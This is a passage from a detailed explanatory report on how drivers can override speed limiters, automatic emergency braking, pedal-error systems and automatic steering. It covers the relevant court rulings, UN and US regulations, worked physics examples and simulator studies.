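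Michaud, who had been driving for 38 years, won at first. Today's Trucking's *Speed Limiter Debate Rolling Again in Ontario* reports that a justice of the peace found that the law violated the Charter's guarantee of life, liberty and security of the person. An appeal overturned that ruling in 2014, and the Ontario Court of Appeal, the province's highest court, upheld the law in *R. v. Michaud* (2015).

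According to *Safety Regulations and the Charter* (2015), a post on the legal blog Double Aspect, the judges accepted that the rule could endanger some drivers by leaving them unable to accelerate out of trouble. This infringed their security of the person under section 7 of the Charter. The court also found the rule overbroad, which in Canadian law means that it restricts some conduct in ways unconnected with its purpose. The rule is meant to make roads safer, but in rare cases it could stop a driver from avoiding a crash.

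But section 1 of the Charter allows governments to limit rights if they can justify doing so in a free and democratic society. Under that test, the court weighed the truckers' risk against the safety of everyone else on the road and concluded that the general benefit justified the rule. York University's *A Reluctant Justification* (2015) calls this the first case in which a court found an infringement of section 7 justified under section 1. The Supreme Court of Canada (2016) refused to hear a further appeal, which left the decision in place.

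A limiter's effect on what the driver can do varies greatly between Michaud's three situations. In a sudden emergency, a heavy truck gains little by accelerating. If a loaded truck at 105 km/h can accelerate at 0.2 m/s², an assumed but reasonable figure, five seconds of full power without a limiter would take it only 2.5 metres further than it would travel at a steady 105 km/h. The limiter has no effect on a truck that is still below 105 km/h, as many are while climbing a ramp. Michaud's own setting would have given him only 4.4 km/h of extra speed to straighten a jack-knifing trailer.

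Overtaking is a better argument for his side, because a slightly higher top speed can nearly halve the time a truck spends alongside another vehicle. Suppose a truck has to gain 60 metres on another doing 100 km/h. At 105 km/h this takes about 43 seconds and 1,260 metres of road. At Michaud's setting it takes about 23 seconds and 700 metres.

The court's reasoning does not transfer easily to a non-overridable version of ISA. Ontario's limiter restricts a truck only near motorway speed, whereas ISA would restrict a car at every speed limit, including on a 50 km/h road, where the car still has plenty of power to accelerate. Even there, braking usually changes the car's position more than accelerating does. Over two seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h gets four metres further than it would at a steady speed if it accelerates at 2 m/s², but ends up about 16 metres short if it brakes at 8 m/s².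 If another vehicle is about to hit the car from behind or from the side, however, only accelerating may help. The risk to the individual driver would therefore arise on more roads than in Michaud's case, and misread signs would add to it.

The court also had to decide whether Ontario was entitled to impose the rule, not whether another design would have been safer. A brief, rationed override, like those in some American fleets, would let a driver speed up to finish overtaking but still prevent hours of driving above the cap, though it would help less in a sudden emergency.

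## Designing the override for automatic braking and stability control

When a speed limiter misreads a sign, the driver has several seconds to override it by pressing harder on the accelerator. But anti-lock brakes (ABS) and electronic stability control (ESC) often finish intervening before the driver notices, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) can stop a car from town speed in under two seconds. The designer therefore has to program in advance many of the decisions the driver would have made with more time.

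### What ABS and ESC take from the driver

A tyre grips best while it is still turning, so ABS releases and restores the brake pressure at a locking wheel several times a second. The driver can no longer lock the wheels, but still decides when to brake. The driver can also still steer, because the front wheels can push the car sideways only while they are rolling.

Drivers rarely have reason to want locked wheels except on loose gravel or in deep snow. There, a locked wheel digs in and piles up material in front of itself, and ABS can lengthen the stop by preventing this. An override would hardly help, since the driver would have to recognise the surface and ask for locked wheels during an emergency. Some off-road vehicles instead have a mode that lets the wheels lock for longer, and the driver selects it before leaving the tarmac.

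The wheel that ESC brakes depends on how the car departs from the driver's steering. ESC typically brakes the inner rear wheel if the car is turning too little, and the outer front wheel if the tail is sliding out. It may also cut engine power. The driver loses some speed and some response from the accelerator, but still chooses the direction, within the limits of the tyres' grip.

There is strong evidence that ESC prevents crashes. Before the United States made it compulsory, the regulator NHTSA compared crashes of the same models with and without it. In 2007 NHTSA estimated that ESC reduces single-vehicle crashes by 34% for cars and 59% for sport utility vehicles. ESC achieves this without an override, but its task is easier than AEB's because it doesn't have to interpret the traffic.

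The ESC "off" button often leaves ESC at least partly on. In many cars a short press switches off only traction control, which cuts power when the driven wheels spin, and a longer press is needed to weaken the stability braking. Some cars keep a reduced form of ESC whatever the driver presses. In some cars, switching off ESC also deactivates AEB, which the driver may not expect. Someone who presses the button to get out of a snowdrift could then drive through town without automatic braking. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*, an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a 2026 proposal that covers such cars under the older versions of the UN rules on AEB. It would require the driver to take at least two deliberate actions to switch off ESC.

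### From detection to full braking

AEB goes through five steps, which can overlap:

1. A radar, a camera or both measure the distance to an object ahead and how quickly it is shrinking. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time to collision. A car doing 50 km/h that is 20 metres from a stationary car has about 1.4 seconds left.
2. The software judges whether the object is solid and in the car's path. A bridge, a metal plate in the road or a car that is just turning off can all cause a false intervention here.
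3. It checks whether the driver is already braking or steering away.
4. It warns the driver. In the version that Inagaki describes, the system also tightens the seat belt at this point.
5. If the driver still seems late, it brakes. Pressure takes a few tenths of a second to build, and on a dry road the car can then slow at about 9 m/s².

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012), an older EU regulation for heavy vehicles, defines the warning phase as the phase directly before emergency braking. For cars and vans, UN Regulation No 152 generally requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, unless the danger appears too late for that. It also requires the system to demand a deceleration of at least 5 m/s² when it brakes.

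### Override and deactivation under the UN rules

According to the introduction to UNECE Regulation No 152, the driver can take control at any time "through a conscious action", for example by steering or by kick-down. In the parallel regulation for trucks and buses, No 131, UNECE uses nearly the same sentence and makes clear that the driver can override the warning as well as the braking.

Steering and kick-down are only examples of inputs that can interrupt the braking. The manufacturer chooses the inputs and gives the testing body a list of them. Under the detailed clause, each must be a positive action that indicates that the driver is aware of the emergency. This requirement suits a driver who sees the danger and prefers to swerve, but it suits a false intervention less well, because when a car brakes on an empty road there is no emergency to be aware of.

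The regulation makes an off switch optional. If the car has one, switching off automatic emergency braking (AEB) must take at least two deliberate actions, and AEB must turn back on when the driver next starts the engine. An automatic restart at traffic lights doesn't count as a new start, so AEB stays off. In 2022 a UN working party approved clearer wording on reinstating AEB after the carmakers' international association proposed clarifications, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

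AEB can also switch itself off, such as when the vehicle is on a test bench. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2020) describes a proposal, adopted by governments, that introduced provisions for this and improved the assessment of how well a system resists false reactions. The European Union's Spanish edition of the rules, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024), contains the text in force since September 2023. The rules may well change again. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* includes a French paper from September 2025 on false activation and driver intervention.

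### The American standard

The American rules nearly reverse these choices. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets out Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No 127. The standard covers vehicles of up to 4,536 kg, according to eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations.

| | UN Regulation No 152 | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
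| Override during braking | Required | Apparently left to the manufacturer |
| Off switch for the driver | Optional, at least two deliberate actions | No control whose sole purpose is to deactivate AEB |
| Automatic deactivation | Allowed in situations that the manufacturer lists | Allowed in certain situations |
| Speeds at which AEB must work for a vehicle ahead | At least 10 to 60 km/h | Above 10 and below 145 km/h |

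Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow a manual off switch for automatic emergency braking (AEB), and it refused. A related rule, reproduced online in CustomsMobile's *§ 595.9*, includes an exemption that lets workshops modify police vehicles so that officers can temporarily deactivate AEB. NHTSA explains that the standard requires only that the car not touch the test object, and does not specify when the brakes engage, how hard they work or any other aspect of AEB's performance. An American driver may therefore have a car in which kick-down overrides AEB, but that is more the manufacturer's choice than a requirement of the standard.

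The ban on contact makes this choice more important. The track tests include speeds up to 100 km/h. To stop just short of a stationary car from 80 km/h, a car that slows at 9 m/s² must start full braking about 27 metres away, 1.2 seconds before it would otherwise hit. A driver who means to swerve can wait longer, because moving two metres sideways takes about 0.9 seconds at a sharp 5 m/s². For a third of a second, then, the system has to brake for an emergency while an attentive driver might still think the situation is manageable. This overlap grows to more than half a second at 100 km/h. At 50 km/h there is none, because full braking can wait until 0.8 seconds before impact, when it is already too late to steer clear.

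Manufacturers also need to allow for variation in when the brakes engage. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, pointed to NHTSA tests of three vehicles in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 80 km/h a car covers more than three metres in that time. The Alliance asked NHTSA to let a car touch the target at up to 10 km/h, or to let it pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. NHTSA rejected both requests. A manufacturer whose cars have to pass every run will be tempted to make them brake earlier, and so interrupt more drivers who were handling the situation themselves.

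NHTSA disagreed that the tests were too hard. One car it tested, which cost less than the average new car, met the requirements, though not on every run in the hardest condition. NHTSA also cited a finding by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the share of vehicles avoiding a stationary car on every run at 70 km/h rose from 10% to 56% in one model year.

Two years later, NHTSA was less confident. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in the press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026) that AEB "has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that AEB still did not consistently avoid contact at high speeds and in poor light.

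The release announces only a proposal, despite its headline. Large manufacturers must still comply by September 2029, and small ones by September 2030, unless NHTSA issues a final rule that moves those dates to 2031 and 2032. The public has 60 days from formal publication to comment, so a final rule is unlikely before 2027. NHTSA has also asked for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking, so other parts of the rule could change too.

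The standard also faces a court challenge. The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the Alliance sued in January 2025 and that the court paused the case in February while the new administration reviewed the rule. The suit was still pending in November 2026, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* ("The United States proposes giving carmakers until 2031"), a Reuters report in French. It adds that the Alliance's head, John Bozzella, expects cars built to the present standard to brake erratically and confuse their drivers. He represents the companies that would have to pay for compliance, but the figures for swerving suggest that his concern has some merit at high speed.

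### Reading the driver's intention

Software can only infer a driver's decision from the positions of the pedals, steering wheel and indicator stalk, and from how fast they are changing. Any of these signals may misrepresent what the driver has decided.

| Signal | What it may show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator held steady | The driver is content with the speed | The driver hasn't seen the danger |
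| Accelerator floored | The driver wants to get clear | The driver meant to brake |
| Accelerator pressed very fast | The driver is acting urgently and on purpose | The driver is panicking, or the braking has thrown the foot forward |
| Accelerator released fast | The driver is about to brake | The driver is only easing off and hasn't seen how close the car ahead is |
| Steering turned sharply | The driver is swerving round the obstacle | The driver is startled, or is following a bend |
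| Indicator on | The driver is about to pull out and pass | The driver forgot to cancel it after the last turn |
| Brake pressed lightly | The driver is dealing with the danger | The driver has misjudged how hard to brake |

A change in the driver's input is usually better evidence of intent than its level. If a driver has held the accelerator a third of the way down for the past minute and keeps it there, that isn't evidence of a decision about the car ahead. If the system treated it as an override, AEB would fail for the inattentive drivers who need it. Pressing the pedal from a third to fully down just after the warning is much better evidence of a decision, although it can still be a mistake.

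The system can also combine signals to infer what the driver intends. A driver who indicates, steers towards the next lane and presses the accelerator is almost certainly overtaking, so the system can briefly suppress its braking and spare the driver an override. But if the car ahead brakes before there is room to pull out, the system has lost some of the time it needed to brake. A cautious designer would delay the braking only while the steering is taking the car clear of the one ahead.

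The designer also has to decide which objects an override covers and how long it lasts. A driver who floors the accelerator to clear a junction has not chosen to override braking for a pedestrian who steps out two seconds later. If the override applies only to the object that triggered the braking, and expires after a few seconds, the system can still brake for other objects.

### The timing of a false intervention

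Suppose AEB brakes at 9 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there. To keep the sums simple, the brakes reach full force at once.

| Seconds after braking starts | Car that was doing 50 km/h | Car that was doing 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34 km/h | 84 km/h |
| 1.0 | 18 km/h | 68 km/h |
| 1.5 | 1 km/h | 51 km/h |
| Standstill | After 1.5 seconds | After 3.1 seconds |

If automatic braking begins at 50 km/h, a driver who needs one second to react will have lost about 32 km/h by the time they can override it. A driver who needs a second and a half will be almost stationary, so overriding will make little difference. If braking begins at 100 km/h, the car will still be travelling at about half its original speed after a second and a half, and an override can still preserve that speed.

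The car behind often matters most. Suppose it follows one second back, also at 50 km/h, and its driver takes a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the first car stops completely, the second hits it at about 24 km/h. If the first driver overrides after one second and holds the remaining 18 km/h, the second car slows down in time with about 3.6 metres to spare. The override prevents the collision only if it comes within about 1.3 seconds. It can therefore help a quick driver, but the margin is a few tenths of a second, and the brakes have to release instantly.

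A driver who responded to a warning 0.8 seconds before the braking by pressing the accelerator would lose only about 6 km/h. But a collision warning prompts people to look up and brake, and they would take longer to press the accelerator because they would first have to work out that the warning was false. They also have little practice, and Inagaki points out that ordinary drivers rarely see emergency braking in action and so have trouble forming an accurate picture of how it works.

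The system could brake gently at first, at 3 m/s², to give the driver half a second to override it. In a false intervention, that half second would slow the car by only about 5 km/h. But in a real emergency, a car travelling at 50 km/h that could just stop in front of a stationary car with full braking would instead hit it at about 32 km/h. A gentle first stage therefore makes sense only if the system can start it earlier, when it is less certain of the danger, which leads to more false interventions, though milder ones.

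The override therefore mainly helps a driver who is already acting, such as one accelerating into a gap when the system intervenes. Protecting everyone else from false braking requires better detection, and software that keeps checking for the obstacle after braking begins and releases the brakes when the obstacle disappears.

### False braking on the road

NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2023 into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle in the road, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in their lane. The investigation was still open in November 2026. The complaints don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other drivers experienced it and didn't report it. It is also unknown how many collisions the system prevented.

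The complete stops are the most informative detail, because a truck braking at 5 m/s² from 105 km/h takes nearly six seconds to stop, which should be long enough for most drivers to override the braking. If those trucks were at highway speed, either the drivers didn't try to override it, perhaps because they didn't know how, or the trucks didn't respond. These two problems have different remedies, and an investigator can tell them apart only if the truck records its pedal positions.

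Truckers commenting on a proposed automatic emergency braking mandate for heavy vehicles told regulators about systems that braked for an overpass's shadow and for guardrails on a curve. Lewie Pugh of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association told a House committee in 2024 that a system that works on cars may not work on an 80,000-pound truck, citing tankers, whose liquid loads move around. A false stop on a loaded truck can do harm even if the driver overrides it partway through.

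In 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars in the United States after a software update caused false collision warnings and could trigger automatic braking. The fault was in the detection, so Tesla corrected it with another update. A better override would have helped only drivers who were quick enough to use it.

False braking can also lead drivers to switch AEB off. In its regulation for trucks and buses, UNECE accepts that no approval test can cover all traffic conditions, but it expects false warnings and false braking to be rare enough not to encourage drivers to do this. Under the American standard, car drivers could not switch AEB off, so they would have to tolerate a poor system or have it repaired.

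### When the override is the mistake

A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake may press harder as the car surges forward, until the pedal reaches the floor. Software that uses kick-down as an override signal will process this mistake as a deliberate override.

The share of kick-downs that are mistakes depends on how often the system brakes falsely. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that AEB brakes in 1,000 real emergencies, in which 1% of drivers floor the accelerator by mistake, and in 100 false ones, in which 20% floor it on purpose. Of the 30 kick-downs, 10 are mistakes. If engineers then reduce the false interventions to 10, there are only 12 kick-downs, and 10 are still mistakes. This example leaves out drivers who accelerate out of real danger. The better AEB becomes at detecting obstacles, the weaker the case for letting a kick-down alone cancel it. Regulation No 152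 lets the manufacturer choose the input, so the manufacturer could also require some steering, or accept a kick-down only if the pedal was already partly pressed. A driver who lifts off the accelerator and then stamps on it again is more likely to have missed the brake.

Older drivers in Japan are eight times as likely as other generations to press the wrong pedal, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*, though this ratio doesn't show how common the error is. The difference explains why Japan proposed international rules in 2022, citing figures on drivers aged 75 and over, according to a UN session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The proposal led to UN Regulation No 175 on "acceleration control for pedal error", which covers systems that use sensors to detect objects in front of and behind the car and prevent sudden, unwanted acceleration towards them.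 The regulation entered into force in June 2025. The 59 parties listed by the United Nations recognise approvals under it, but each decides whether to make the system compulsory.

Japan has decided to require new models of automatic car to have a system that counters mistaken presses of the accelerator from September 2028. The test starts with the car at a standstill, an obstacle 1 or 1.5 metres ahead and the accelerator fully down. The car must either avoid hitting the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% more slowly than it would without the system. A car that accelerates at 3 m/s² covers 1.5 metres in one second and reaches 11 km/h, so a driver who takes a second to notice the mistake notices too late to prevent the collision. The system therefore has to override the accelerator immediately, based only on the pedal input and the presence of the obstacle.

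Refusing costs little here, because few people need full power with a wall a metre ahead. But the obstacle may be a hedge, a snowbank or the lowered arm of a level crossing with a train on the way, and the driver then has to be able to insist. The designer can provide for this in several ways:

- Holding the pedal down for a few seconds is simple, but a confused driver who thinks it is the brake will hold it too.
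- Releasing the pedal fully and pressing again separates the two cases better, though a panicking driver may pump the pedal.
- A button is hard to press by mistake, but a frightened driver may not find it.
- Limiting the car to walking pace instead of stopping it lets the driver push slowly through a hedge or a barrier arm without doing anything special, at the price of a slow bump when there really is a wall.

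The last of these seems the best starting point for the level crossing, because it doesn't require the driver to remember a procedure when there is no time to do so. It is unsuitable when the obstacle is a person. In that case, the designer has more reason to stop the car and require the driver to release the pedal and press it again.

The software that rejects an accelerator press at a standstill has to be coordinated with the software that accepts one as an override at speed. A car accelerating from rest at 3 m/s² passes 10 km/h in less than a second. AEB may begin to work at about that speed, and it might treat the floored accelerator as an override. The same mistaken press would then defeat AEB after the first system had only slowed the car. To prevent this, the car has to record how the press began. If it began as a suspected pedal error, the accelerator should not override AEB until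 the driver has released it.

There is still little public evidence on how drivers behave when a car blocks accelerator input. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 175* lists papers from March 2026, including an analysis of Korean cases, a set of research questions and a plan by manufacturers' and suppliers' associations for a driving-simulator experiment.

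## Designing the override for automatic steering

A driver overrides automatic steering with the steering wheel, which the system is also turning, whereas overriding automatic braking requires a different control, usually the accelerator. The steering override is easy to learn because the driver only has to steer where they want to go. But a deliberate override is hard to distinguish from a tight grip, because a frightened driver who clenches the wheel also resists the motor.

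A wrong steering movement can also create a collision where there was no danger before. False braking leaves the car in its own lane, but a false swerve can quickly put it in front of a truck. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If it accelerates sideways at 1 m/s², a gentle correction, it reaches the lane line in about 1.3 seconds. At 5 m/s², a sharp swerve, it takes under 0.6 seconds. A driver who needs a second to react can stop the gentle drift in time but not the swerve.

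Engineers accept this risk because steering can avoid collisions that braking cannot. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reports that, above a certain speed, steering is more effective than braking when less than about two seconds remain before impact.

### Three ways to share a steering wheel

When the driver and the motor both apply torque to an ordinary steering column, engineers call this haptic shared control, because the driver feels how the system is steering. Drivers can refuse the help by tensing their arms, unless the motor is too strong to resist (Li, Li and colleagues, 2017, *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving*).

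The other two designs need steer-by-wire, in which no shaft has to connect the steering wheel to the front wheels. Software reads the angle of the steering wheel and sets the angle of the front wheels. In one design, it blends the driver's command with its own, giving each a weight. In the other, it disconnects the steering wheel from the front wheels, so the driver's steering has no effect until the manoeuvre ends.

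Suppliers also combine these ideas. *Pairdriver™ Steering Collaborative Control for Automated Driving* (Shoji, Nakade and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system from the Japanese steering manufacturer JTEKT. The software measures the driver's torque, uses a model of the steering to calculate the angle this torque would normally produce, and adds that angle to the automation's target angle. A simulated spring pulls the wheel back towards the automation's path. In a road test, the automation stayed on while a driver steered round roadworks for about six seconds and felt only a small torque.

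If the driver lets go, the car returns to the path the automation had planned. This is useful if the driver has only steered slightly away from a truck, but dangerous if the driver was steering round something the system can't detect. Shoji and colleagues leave the safety of this return to the path-planning software.

### What 50 newtons means at the wheel

UN Regulation No 79, which covers steering equipment, limits the force a driver needs to override automatic steering to 50 newtons. The limit applies to short corrective interventions, lane keeping and emergency steering. A system that disconnects the steering wheel from the tyres can't meet this requirement, because no force on the steering wheel will change the car's direction.

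The limit is a force at the rim of the wheel, but the car's sensor measures torque in the steering column. The designer multiplies the force by the wheel's radius to get the torque. At a radius of 0.19 metres, the 50-newton limit equals a torque of 9.5 newton-metres (Nm). On a truck's wheel with a radius of 0.23 metres, it equals 11.5 Nm. A torque setting copied from the truck to the car would therefore require about 60 newtons at the rim, which exceeds the limit.

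The limit only caps how hard the system can resist, and many lane-centring systems switch off well below it. Shoji and colleagues explain that designers can set a low threshold for these systems because they steer gently, so control passes smoothly to the driver. If a stronger system releases abruptly, a driver pushing with 9 Nm will turn the wheel further than intended, so the motor's torque should fade out over a few tenths of a second.

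Some research prototypes exceed the limit. *Validation of critical maneuvers based on shared control* (Marcano, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a system that normally applied up to 3 Nm of torque but raised this maximum to 12 Nm when a motorcycle entered the car's lane less than 50 metres away. On a wheel with a radius of 0.19 metres, a driver would need about 63 newtons to overcome 12 Nm.

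Eight people drove in the simulator at 105 km/h, with and without the system. Without it, they crashed into the motorcycle in 7 of 72 encounters and left the road once. With it, they crashed in 2 of 81, both times with the same driver. Near misses fell from 28 to 16. On average, drivers were as satisfied with the system as with steering unaided. Some found the sudden intervention unpleasant but still wanted it in an emergency.

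A separate test of dangerous overtaking used at most 8 Nm of torque, or about 42 newtons on the same wheel. Near misses with oncoming cars fell from 26 in 46 encounters to 13 in 41, though one driver with the system left the road completely. A system that stays within the legal limit may therefore help. But the danger was real in both tests, so the results don't show whether these drivers could have overcome either torque if the system had been wrong.

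### The extra effort of a blended command

A blended system doesn't have to push against the driver's hands, but it can still make them work harder. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give the usual formula:

*steering command* = *λ* × *driver's command* + (1 − *λ*) × *system's command*

The weight *λ* (lambda) ranges from 0, where the system steers alone, to 1, where the driver does. Suppose a driver wants the effect of turning the wheel 20° to the left to get round a parked van. The table shows how far the driver would have to turn the wheel.

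| Driver's weight | System also wants 20° left | System wants to go straight on | System wants 20° right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20° | 20° | 20° |
| 0.75 | 20° | 27° | 33° |
| 0.5 | 20° | 40° | 60° |
| 0.25 | 20° | 80° | 140° |
| 0 | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The driver doesn't notice the blending when they and the system agree. When they disagree, the driver has to turn the wheel further, both to cancel the system's input and to make up for the software scaling down their own. At a weight of 0.25, a small manoeuvre takes more than a third of a full turn of the wheel, and the driver has to work this out while approaching the van.

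Li and colleagues modelled how a driver might adapt to a system that blends its steering commands with the driver's. Their simulated driver has learned how the blending works and balances staying close to the intended path against turning the wheel less. The penalty for turning the wheel grows with the square of the angle. If the system is steering straight ahead, halving the weight given to the driver's command doubles the angle needed for the same turn and so quadruples the penalty. The simulated driver will then turn the wheel less than the full amount needed and follow a path between the one it intended and the system's. In an empty lane this may be a sensible compromise, but if the driver is trying to pass a van while the system is steering to stay behind it, the path between them may lead into the van's rear corner.

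With fixed weights, giving more help to a driver who agrees with the system also means hindering one who doesn't. Li and colleagues added a detector that monitors the driver's recent steering and shifts the weight when the driver seems to want a different path. They tested it on a simulated driver with built-in knowledge of the system, so the results don't show how a person would react on first discovering that the car turned less than they had steered.

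The detector also needs to collect steering data over a short period, and an emergency leaves the least time for this. The delay matters little for occasional lane corrections. For a sudden swerve, a designer could make any firm steering input immediately restore full weight to the driver's input, but a frightened driver could then cancel a correct intervention.

### Strong and weak motors in an emergency

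Bhardwaj and colleagues, from the University of Michigan and the Toyota Research Institute, tested the trade-off between helping a mistaken driver and obeying a correct one. Forty-eight people aged 20 to 30 drove a simulator at a constant 60 km/h and could not brake. Pedestrians, deer or vehicles entered their lane about one second ahead of them, and the system steered left to avoid the obstacle.

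The participants were in three groups of 16. Two groups shared control of the wheel with a motor, which pushed harder the further the wheel was from the system's target angle. The motor was about three times as stiff for one group as for the other, and "impedance" in the study's title refers to this stiffness. For the third group, the software ignored the drivers' steering while the system was acting, although the wheel still moved in their hands.

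The system worked correctly at the first eight obstacles, then failed without warning. For half of each group, it did nothing when an obstacle appeared, and for the other half, it steered into oncoming traffic when the lane ahead was clear. The table gives the number of collisions.

| What the system did | Weak motor | Strong motor | Driver's steering ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered correctly round an obstacle | 29 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
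| Did nothing at an obstacle | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Steered into oncoming traffic | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

When the system was right, every reduction in the driver's influence significantly reduced collisions. When it wrongly swerved, drivers with the weak motor did significantly better than both other groups. Drivers with the strong motor could also override the system, but in seven cases out of eight this didn't prevent the collision. They said they had recognised the fault but found it hard to overpower the motor in time.

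The motor settings help to explain why. Holding the wheel 30° away from the angle the system wants takes about 3 Nm against the weak motor and nearly 10 Nm against the strong one. On a wheel with a radius of 0.19 metres, the strong motor passes the legal limit of 50 newtons at about 29° and the weak one at about 91°. A manufacturer could keep the strong motor's quick response to small differences but cap its torque to stay within the legal limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't test this combination.

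The differences in the middle row of the table were not statistically significant. When the system did nothing, drivers had no motor to overcome, so the motor's strength could have affected them only through what they had come to expect. Participants whose steering the system normally ignored said they had relied on the system and reacted late or not at all. All participants had been told the system would always help.

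The first and last rows allow a rough comparison of the two motors. The strong motor prevented 18 more collisions per 100 correct swerves but caused 50 more per 100 false ones. It therefore results in fewer collisions overall only if there are fewer than about 36 false swerves for every 100 correct ones. Only eight drivers in each group faced the false swerve, so the true figure could be quite different. The simulator also made false swerves unusually dangerous, because each led into oncoming traffic and the driver couldn't brake. But in normal driving, real emergencies are so rare that even a good detector may produce more false swerves than correct ones, as in the earlier example of blocked lane changes.

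Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest giving the system more authority when it is confident and less when it isn't. This should help in fog or where the lane markings are worn, but it won't help when the system is confidently wrong, as it may be if it has mistaken a shadow for a pedestrian. Confidence scores are therefore useful only if the designer has checked, on recorded drives, that false detections receive low scores.

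### Drivers who resist a correct swerve

The 29 collisions with the weak motor happened while the system was steering correctly. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute such collisions to drivers who resist the steering when it startles them. The system may turn the wheel before the driver has seen the pedestrian, and a driver who feels the wheel jerk naturally tries to hold it still.

A driver's resistance can also cause trouble when it stops. A few cars with the strong motor went past the edge of the road. Bhardwaj and colleagues think the drivers of these cars may have resisted the motor at first, then seen the obstacle and stopped resisting. The motor, which had been pushing against their arms, would then have turned the wheel too far.

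Drivers also intervene during automated driving. *Driver Interventions during Emergency Manoeuvres by Level-3 Automated Vehicles (Second Report)* (Homma, Kuriyama and Kodaka, 2023) describes a simulator experiment in which many drivers intervened while the car was steering itself out of danger. Those who intervened while it was steering particularly hard tended to increase the risk.

Timing could help distinguish a startled driver from one who has made a decision. A reflex opposes the motor's first movement almost immediately, whereas a decision takes longer and usually involves steering in a particular direction. The system could continue against resistance for the first 0.3 seconds and then yield if the driver was still pushing. During a false swerve at 5 m/s², the car would move about 20 centimetres sideways in that time. In half a second, it would move about 60 centimetres, most of the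 room in the lane. Even during the 0.3-second delay, the motor would have to stay within the legal limit, so a strong driver could still overpower it.

A delay also wouldn't help a driver who freezes and holds the steering wheel straight. The only remedies are a stronger motor or disconnecting the steering wheel, and both reduce a driver's ability to override the system when the driver is right.

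The steering can also injure a driver whose arm is inside the wheel when it spins. Shoji and colleagues propose using their simulated spring to limit the force on the arm, although this lets the car depart from its escape path. Steer-by-wire could turn the tyres without turning the steering wheel, but they consider it too expensive for some vehicles.

Some cars avoid most conflicts between the driver and the steering motor by waiting for the driver to begin the swerve. Evasive steering assist then adds a small torque in the direction the driver has chosen. It does nothing for a driver who hasn't seen the obstacle, and it may help a driver steer into a cyclist unless it also checks the space alongside the car.

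### When an automated car may ignore the driver's steering

UN Regulation No 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on a motorway and the person behind the wheel need not watch the road. UNECE describes the activated system as in primary control of the vehicle. The regulation originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021).

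The person can normally take over by steering. But when a collision is imminent and braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent it, the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, and the regulation then allows two exceptions:

- During the manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off until the imminent danger of a collision has passed.
- At any time, it may reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input if it detects that this input is creating an imminent danger of a collision.

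Both exceptions are optional, so a manufacturer may still let the driver interrupt the system. The clearest case for the second exception is a driver steering into an occupied lane. If the lane is empty, that exception gives no reason to block the driver, but the first may still allow the system to continue steering.

Simulator results support treating the two situations differently. In *Driver Interventions during Emergency Manoeuvres by Level-3 Automated Vehicles* (Homma, Kuriyama and Kodaka), the system stopped its emergency manoeuvre when the driver intervened. This reduced the risk of a collision when no vehicle was alongside and increased it when one was.

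The Japan Automobile Research Institute then studied what drivers think of a car that cancels their steering (Kuriyama, Homma and Kodaka, 2024, *Subjective Acceptability of Canceling a Driver Steering Intervention during Emergency Manoeuvre*). Forty-two of the institute's staff sat in a moving simulator while the simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h, two seconds behind another car. The car ahead hit a crashed vehicle and stopped instantly. The automated car began braking 0.3 seconds later, reaching a deceleration of 9 m/s², but still hit the car ahead at 23 km/h.

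In Kuriyama and colleagues' study, a steering torque of 5 Nm switched the automation off in normal driving. During the emergency braking, the system cancelled any steering and pushed the wheel back towards the centre with up to 15 Nm, or about 79 newtons on a wheel with a radius of 0.19 metres. Half the participants had a stream of cars in the lane to their right, the nearest 5.3 metres behind, so swerving would have caused a collision. For the other half, that lane was empty and swerving would have avoided the crash.

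Among participants with cars alongside, 4 of the 8 who rated the system were at least slightly satisfied with it. Among those with an empty lane, 7 of 10 were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Few people gave ratings, presumably because few tried to steer. The ratings fit the outcomes, since the system protected the people with cars alongside but made those with an empty lane have a crash they could have avoided.

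Even so, only half of the drivers whom the system had protected were persuaded by the presence of the car alongside. That car was behind them, and they were looking ahead when the emergency began, so some may not have known why the steering wheel pushed back. A light in the mirror on that side might alert them to the car if it came on within a fraction of a second.

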